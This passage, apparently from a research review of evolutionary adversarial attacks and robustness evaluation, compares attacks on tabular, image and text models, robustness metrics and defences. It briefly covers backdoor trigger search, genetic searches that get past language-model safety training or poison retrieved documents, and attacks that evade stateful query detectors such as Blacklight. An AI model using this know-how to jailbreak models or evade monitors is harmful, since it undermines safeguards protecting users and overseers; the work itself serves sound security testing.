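On the credit network, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the model on 22% of the records, but every altered record broke a rule. Repairing the records with a mathematical solver removed the violations, but the repaired records no longer fooled the model. The best alternative, C-PGD, subtracts penalties for broken rules from the loss that the gradient attack maximises. It failed completely on the botnet data, whose 360 rules produced gradients that pointed in different or opposite directions.

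MoEvA2 needed more generations when it had more variables to change. With 100 generations, it succeeded on 97.48% of the credit records, where it could change 28 fields, but on only 12.92% of the botnet records, where it could change 432. With 500 generations, its success rate on the botnet records rose to 99.48%. The two datasets also differ in their rules and models, so the number of variables may not be the only cause.

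Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradients to follow. They are also harder for an evolutionary search to attack, because a forest's confidence stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold in one of its trees. Many small changes therefore give the search no information.

### Backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone adds images with a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to a model's training data. The trained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. *LADDER* (2024) describes an evolutionary search for triggers. The search balances the attack's effectiveness against its stealth, both in the visible image and in its frequency spectrum. It builds triggers from low-frequency waves to make them more robust.

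Combining the goals in *LADDER* into a single loss and optimizing it with gradients gave a result that was sensitive to the weight given to each goal, a familiar problem with this approach. According to the paper, the evolutionary search works without access to the target model's parameters, but its triggers are weaker against defenders who can inspect the model. The experiments cover only convolutional networks for images.

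Fully evaluating a trigger requires training a model on the altered data, which takes far more computation than a query. A compact encoding such as coarse waves is therefore even more valuable when searching for triggers than when attacking a trained model.

### Language models and agents

Evolutionary attacks on language models search over whole texts, such as requests or documents that a model consults before it answers. Dong and colleagues review this work in their 2026 survey. Attackers usually try to get past a model's safety training while keeping the text readable, close in meaning to the original request and hard to detect. Many also want one text to work on several models. Some methods treat attack success and similarity in meaning as separate objectives, while others combine the goals into one score.

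Early studies showed that a genetic search can get past safety training without gradients. Later studies produced more readable texts that transferred better between models. Other attacks alter the documents that a model looks up, which can degrade its answers. Agents carry out tasks with tools over many steps, so the search has to judge their actions instead of a single answer. Dong and colleagues consider this area immature, with little research on agents that have lasting memories, work in groups or control robots.

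A Pareto front is not always the best result for testing such systems, because two attacks with the same success rate and readability can expose different weaknesses, and the front gives no reason to keep both. Quality-diversity algorithms divide possible behaviours into categories and keep the best attack found in each. Several research groups have used them to find a wide range of failures in language models.

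It is hard to tell how much evolution contributes to these results. Dong and colleagues note that studies often change the encoding, the scoring, the feedback and the query budget at the same time, and call for controlled comparisons with other black-box methods. Some newer attacks also use a language model to rewrite the candidates, so the rewriting may account for much of the improvement. Running the same rewriting model with the same budget but random selection would test this.

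### Where evolutionary search has an advantage over gradients

MoEvA2's results suggest that domain rules make gradient attacks almost useless. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, challenged this with a better gradient attack, CAPGD. It adapts its step size, carries over part of the previous step and tries a second time from a random starting point. After each step, it recalculates any field that is calculated from the others, such as the instalment.

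They tested CAPGD and MoEvA2 on five neural networks for each of four datasets. The table shows the number of networks on which each attack left fewer records correctly classified than the other.

| Data | Rules between fields | CAPGD better | MoEvA2 better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Credit | About 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Intensive-care patients | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
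| Botnet traffic | 360 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

CAPGD won on ten networks and MoEvA2 on eight. CAPGD was also faster, taking 1 to 9 seconds per test while MoEvA2 took 48 to 165. Gradient attacks can therefore still work under a few dozen rules, and much of MoEvA2's original lead came from being compared with a weak competitor.

The botnet data still support evolutionary search. CAPGD fooled none of the five networks on any record, while MoEvA2 reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 0% and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. But MoEvA2 had no effect on two others, even with ten times as many generations. Only one dataset had hundreds of rules, so it is unclear whether the gradient attack failed because of the number of rules or their form.

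Each attack also succeeds on records where the other fails, 477 for CAPGD and 953 for MoEvA2 across all the tests. Simonetto and colleagues therefore recommend running CAPGD first and using the evolutionary search only where it fails. This combination, CAA, was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone, and another attack beat it in only one of the 20 tests.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, applied CAA to models without gradients, including XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Only CAA's evolutionary part can work on XGBoost, and it reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 67.9% to 10.3% on rejected loans and from 97.4% to 16.3% on phishing addresses.

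Evolutionary search also helped against TabICL, a transformer that predicts from examples supplied with each query. TabICL's accuracy on phishing addresses was 82.9% under CAPGD and 20.2% under the full CAA. More gradient steps made little difference, but raising the number of generations from 50 to 200 more than halved the remaining accuracy. Gradients can be computed for this model, so their availability alone does not determine which attack is stronger.

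Discrete variables weaken gradient attacks, but simple heuristics can still work. Against a small convolutional network that classifies news topics, the greedy search TextFooler succeeded on 90.0% of the texts with an average of 191 queries, while the evolutionary attack HydraText succeeded on 87.1% with 957. HydraText's extra queries did yield smaller changes: it changed 9.5% of the words, compared with 11.2% for TextFooler. On text, a greedy search is therefore a more demanding baseline for an evolutionary attack than a gradient method designed for pixels.

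## Using the trade-off front to measure and improve robustness

A trade-off front provides much more information than most robustness tests record. It gives the lowest confidence that a search could reach at each perturbation size, whereas a single adversarial example shows only that the model fails at one size. A defender can use the front to see whether the model fails suddenly or gradually, and how close it comes to failing before the label changes.

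### Accuracy at a single size

The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attack may use any perturbation up to a fixed size. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three large conferences reported results for only one perturbation size. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified under attack.

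| l-infinity limit | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin training with adversarial examples | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training gives the best of the four networks at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, so the choice of limit decides the ranking.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robust accuracy at every attack size instead. The curve requires only the smallest working attack for each image. If the smallest attacks for four images have sizes 2, 3, 5 and 9, robust accuracy is 100% at size 1, 50% at size 4 and 0% from size 9 upwards. The curve therefore uses one point from each image's front and leaves out the confidences.

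Current rankings have the same problem. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved the perturbation limit away from the value that RobustBench, a public ranking, uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places under the l2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under the l-infinity norm.

### The adversarial hypervolume

In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed a measure that also uses the confidences. For one image, let F(z) be the lowest margin between the correct label and its strongest competitor that an attack can reach with a perturbation of size z, counting negative margins as zero. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under F up to a limit ε, with the sizes rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

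AH = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε F(z) dz ≈ (F(ε/N) + F(2ε/N) + … + F(ε)) / N

This version of the hypervolume is the average margin over all sizes up to the limit, and a model's score is its mean over the test images. It measures the region between the origin and the front, so it rises as the model becomes harder to fool, whereas the ordinary hypervolume rises as the attacks improve.

Suppose a tester attacks three models on the same image at four sizes and finds these margins:

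| Size | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 4/255 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 6/255 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Adversarial hypervolume** | **0.45** | **0.19** | **0.45** |

At 8/255, models 1 and 2 both still give the correct label by the same margin, but model 1 keeps much more of its confidence over the whole range. Model 3 has the same hypervolume as model 1, yet it gives the wrong label at a perturbation of 6/255. Because hypervolume is an average, it doesn't show the perturbation size at which a model fails, so a tester still needs the curve.

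Guo and colleagues take their robustness measure from multi-objective optimisation, but they use a gradient attack rather than an evolutionary search. They run the attack separately at ten fixed perturbation sizes, with 20 steps each, which takes about 200 gradient calculations per image.

Ten sizes seem to be enough. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of sizes, and it was negligible beyond ten in their test. However, they measured it against an estimate that used only 20 sizes.

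These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 0% | 0.061 |
| ResNet-18, new training method | 54.7% | 0.462 |
| ResNet-18, earlier defence | 57.7% | 0.364 |
| WideResNet-34-10, earlier defence | 61.8% | 0.499 |
| WideResNet-28-10, earlier defence | 72.4% | 0.429 |

The undefended network is weak by both measures, but the measures rank the other networks differently. The network with the highest robust accuracy has a lower hypervolume than a small network that fails on far more images.

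Differences in confidence probably explain this. Suppose a network with two labels gives raw outputs that differ by 0.5, giving probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 and a margin of 0.24. Multiplying all raw outputs by ten raises the margin to 0.99. The predictions and the smallest working attacks stay the same, but the hypervolume rises. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they left artificially generated images out of the training data. Robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, while the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reporting both measures.

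They also present the hypervolume as a way to detect small gains from weak defences, such as JPEG compression, but their results do not support this. They tested three such defences under two norms. Robust accuracy rose slightly in all six cases, but the hypervolume fell below that of the undefended network in five.

Replacing every positive margin with 1 would remove the dependence on confidence. The measure would then be the average robust accuracy over all sizes, which is the area under the robustness curve. It would still depend on how accurate a model is before any attack, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using this area to compare models with different starting accuracies.

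### Evolving the attack instead of the perturbation

A defender can also use an MOEA to design the robustness test. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, is reliable but slow. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) therefore used a memetic algorithm, which combines evolutionary search with local search, to look for attack sequences that leave a model with low robust accuracy and take little time.

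Each candidate is a sequence of up to four existing gradient attacks. For each attack, the algorithm chooses the method, the loss function, the perturbation limit, the number of steps and the starting point, which is either the original image or the output of an earlier attack in the sequence. A candidate has at most 20 variables, so the search avoids the difficulties of changing thousands of pixel values. It works as follows:

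1. Sort the images by the model's loss and pick 36 at even intervals, so that the sample includes both easy and hard images.
2. Create 40 random sequences and run each of them on the sample.
3. For 20 generations, apply crossover, mutation and NSGA-II's selection. In each generation, also take one sequence from the first front, try changing its settings one at a time and keep the best result.
4. Run a few sequences of different lengths on all the images and improve the best one by further local search.

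The last step picks the sequence with the lowest robust accuracy and uses time only to break ties. The user therefore receives one attack instead of a front.

The search took three GPU days per model. The predecessor, *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020), uses NSGA-II without local search and took 20 GPU days in the same comparison. The table gives robust accuracy and running time on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 0.031. For the last column, Sun and colleagues reused the attack they had found for the first model.

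| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack searched for this model | Attack searched for the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 50.8%, 91 min | 50.6%, 10 min | 50.6%, 10 min |
| MART | 56.6%, 124 min | 56.4%, 17 min | 56.6%, 19 min |
| TRADES | 51.6%, 123 min | 51.6%, 18 min | 51.6%, 22 min |
| Feature scattering | 37.2%, 166 min | 36.6%, 17 min | 36.8%, 16 min |
| Manifold regularisation | 6.0%, 9 min | 1.8%, 11 min | 3.6%, 5 min |

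With 500 images, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is one image, so on most of these models the searched attack is faster than AutoAttack but not meaningfully stronger. The exception is the manifold regularisation model, which the searched attack fooled on 21 more images than AutoAttack did. Under the l2 norm, AutoAttack was stronger on the same model, reducing its accuracy to 20.6%, compared with 23.4% for the searched attack.

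The search takes three GPU days, or 4,320 minutes, and the attack it finds saves 81 minutes per 500-image test on the first model. The savings make up for the search time after about 53 such tests, or after three tests of 10,000 images if running time grows in proportion. Reusing one attack on many models is more efficient, since the reused attack was nearly as strong in these tests and needs no new search.

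The starting points affect both the measured robust accuracy and the running time. Sun and colleagues tried all 24 combinations of starting points for one sequence of four attacks and left everything else unchanged. Robust accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 5.0%, and running time from about 6 to 14 minutes.

There is some evidence that evolutionary search helps in choosing attack sequences. *A³D* (2022) compared several search methods, and NSGA-II found a better front than random search. However, NSGA-II was the slowest method, and differential evolution did best for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

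Scionis and colleagues later used a much simpler rule for a similar problem. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. They then tested the resulting sets on 13 defences not used in the selection. Under the l2 norm, a set with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under the l1 norm, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Evolutionary methods for designing attacks should have to beat this greedy baseline.

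### A weak search makes a model look safe

NSGA-II's 16-pixel attack on the spaniel photograph discussed earlier proved only that the smallest successful perturbation has at most 16 pixels, and a simple clean-up then reduced the attack to two pixels. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation but cannot show that the bound is tight.

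If the search is weak, the confidence it finds at every perturbation size along the front is too high, so the robustness curve and the adversarial hypervolume are too high as well.

The ImageNet results for the adversarial hypervolume seem to suffer from this. At a limit of 4/255, the attack by Guo and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 63.3% to 60.6%, and that of a ResNet-18 from 51.9% to 49.0%. Sun and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the same limit on what appear to be the same two networks, and accuracy fell from 57.3% to 31.3% for the ResNet-50 and from 47.5% to 22.3% for the ResNet-18. Different test images can hardly explain such a large gap, so the attack used to compute the hypervolumes probably had a wrong setting.

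A tester can reduce the risk of overestimating robustness by running several attacks and recording, for each image, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Adding another attack can only lower this estimate. An evolutionary search is worth including even if it is weaker on average, because any adversarial example it finds is valid evidence against the model.

Only verification can supply the missing lower bound, by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size works. *RobustBench* (2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that the lower bounds from certification are often far too low. Verification has progressed for sparse attacks. *FocusBranch* (2026) tries to prove that no change of up to 3, 4, 5 or 6 pixels can fool a network on a given image. It succeeded in 87.8% of 3,189 cases, with a time limit of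 30 minutes for most of them. The rate was 99.8% for three pixels and 86.6% for five.

Combining search and verification can narrow down the size of the smallest attack. If a search finds an attack that changes seven pixels and verification rules out attacks that change five or fewer, the smallest attack changes six or seven. But *FocusBranch* tested its CIFAR-10 network and its largest network against changes to only three pixels, while the ImageNet attacks described earlier changed dozens of pixels or more than a hundred.

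### Defences that interfere with the search

Some defences make a model's weaknesses harder to find without removing them. The RND defence discussed earlier, for example, does this by adding noise. Suppose the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the true confidences of two candidates differ by 0.01. An attacker who compares them using one query each then picks the wrong candidate about 36% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the attacker has to average about 22 queries per candidate.

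In a multi-objective search, the noise affects only the confidence, because the attacker can calculate the size of a perturbation without the model. The noise can still distort the front, because a candidate with one confidence reading that is low by chance may look non-dominated and survive for many generations unless the attacker queries it again. The protection can be modest, since RND lowered SA-MOO's performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

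Another option is to watch for similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several systems that store information about past queries and raise an alarm when many new ones resemble them. Blacklight, for example, compares compact fingerprints of the images. Another system looks for queries on which the model's two highest confidences are nearly equal, because an attack has to approach the boundary between classes.

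Evolutionary attacks should be easy for such systems to detect, because all their candidates are versions of one image. Two SA-MOO candidates for a CIFAR-10 image differ in at most 48 of 1,024 pixels, so at least 95% of each image is the same. However, harmless traffic can also contain very similar images, such as successive stills from a security camera, and these may set off a false alarm.

Attackers can also adapt. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight detected one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time, but the paper's new attack evaded it much more often. The work on stateful detection also reports evading Blacklight with a modified version of an older attack.

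A developer who wants to measure a model's robustness should switch these defences off, because they do not change the smallest perturbation that fools the model. An attacker with a similar model can run the search on that model and send the target only the finished image. Guo and colleagues left query detection out of their study because it protects a deployed system rather than the model itself.

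### Training on the examples a search finds

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Simonetto and colleagues tested this with MoEvA2, their evolutionary attack for tabular data with domain rules. They also tried adding artificial rules. For a pair of important fields, they created an extra field that is 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. An attack that moves one of the two values across its average must also update the extra field. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate.

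| Model and data | No defence | Retraining | Artificial rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, credit | 97.5% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Neural network, botnet traffic | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | Not tested |
| Random forest, credit | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| Random forest, botnet traffic | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Random forest, malware | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Random forest, phishing addresses | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

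Retraining helped in every case, but by very different amounts. The quality of the examples also mattered. On the credit network, retraining on examples from the gradient attack C-PGD lowered MoEvA2's success rate only to 94.9%, although these examples came from the same original records as the MoEvA2 examples. Retraining on more MoEvA2 examples lowered the rate further, to 82.0%.

These numbers are also upper bounds on robustness, because the same search supplied the training examples and tested the result. A rate of 0.8% may mean the botnet model has become robust, or only that it now resists this particular search. The benefit of the artificial rules is even more doubtful, because an attack that recalculates dependent fields after each step, as the later CAPGD does, could satisfy them automatically.

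The experiment also does not test whether training on a variety of adversarial examples helps. MoEvA2 returns a set of solutions for each record, but Simonetto and colleagues trained on only the one that the model misclassified most confidently.

Training on adversarial examples of different sizes may help. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two networks changed slope close to the perturbation limit used in training, which may indicate overfitting to that limit. The closest test of a remedy comes from Guo and colleagues, whose training method raises the limit steadily from near zero to its full value. This improved robust accuracy over a fixed limit by 1.7 percentage points under the l-infinity norm and 2.2 under the l2 norm. The artificially generated images contributed much more, 13.9 and 12.5 points. The training examples came from a gradient attack, with one size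 at a time, so the result is only weak evidence about training on an evolved front.

Other researchers use evolutionary search to choose the training examples. According to Dong and colleagues, EMO-GAT uses NSGA-II to select adversarial examples from different attacks and set their proportions. The search aims for high accuracy under each attack and penalizes lost accuracy on clean images. Each point on the resulting front is a usable training set. To test whether the variety within an attack front helps, researchers would have to train one model on several examples from each front and another on the same total number of examples, taking one from each of a larger number of fronts.
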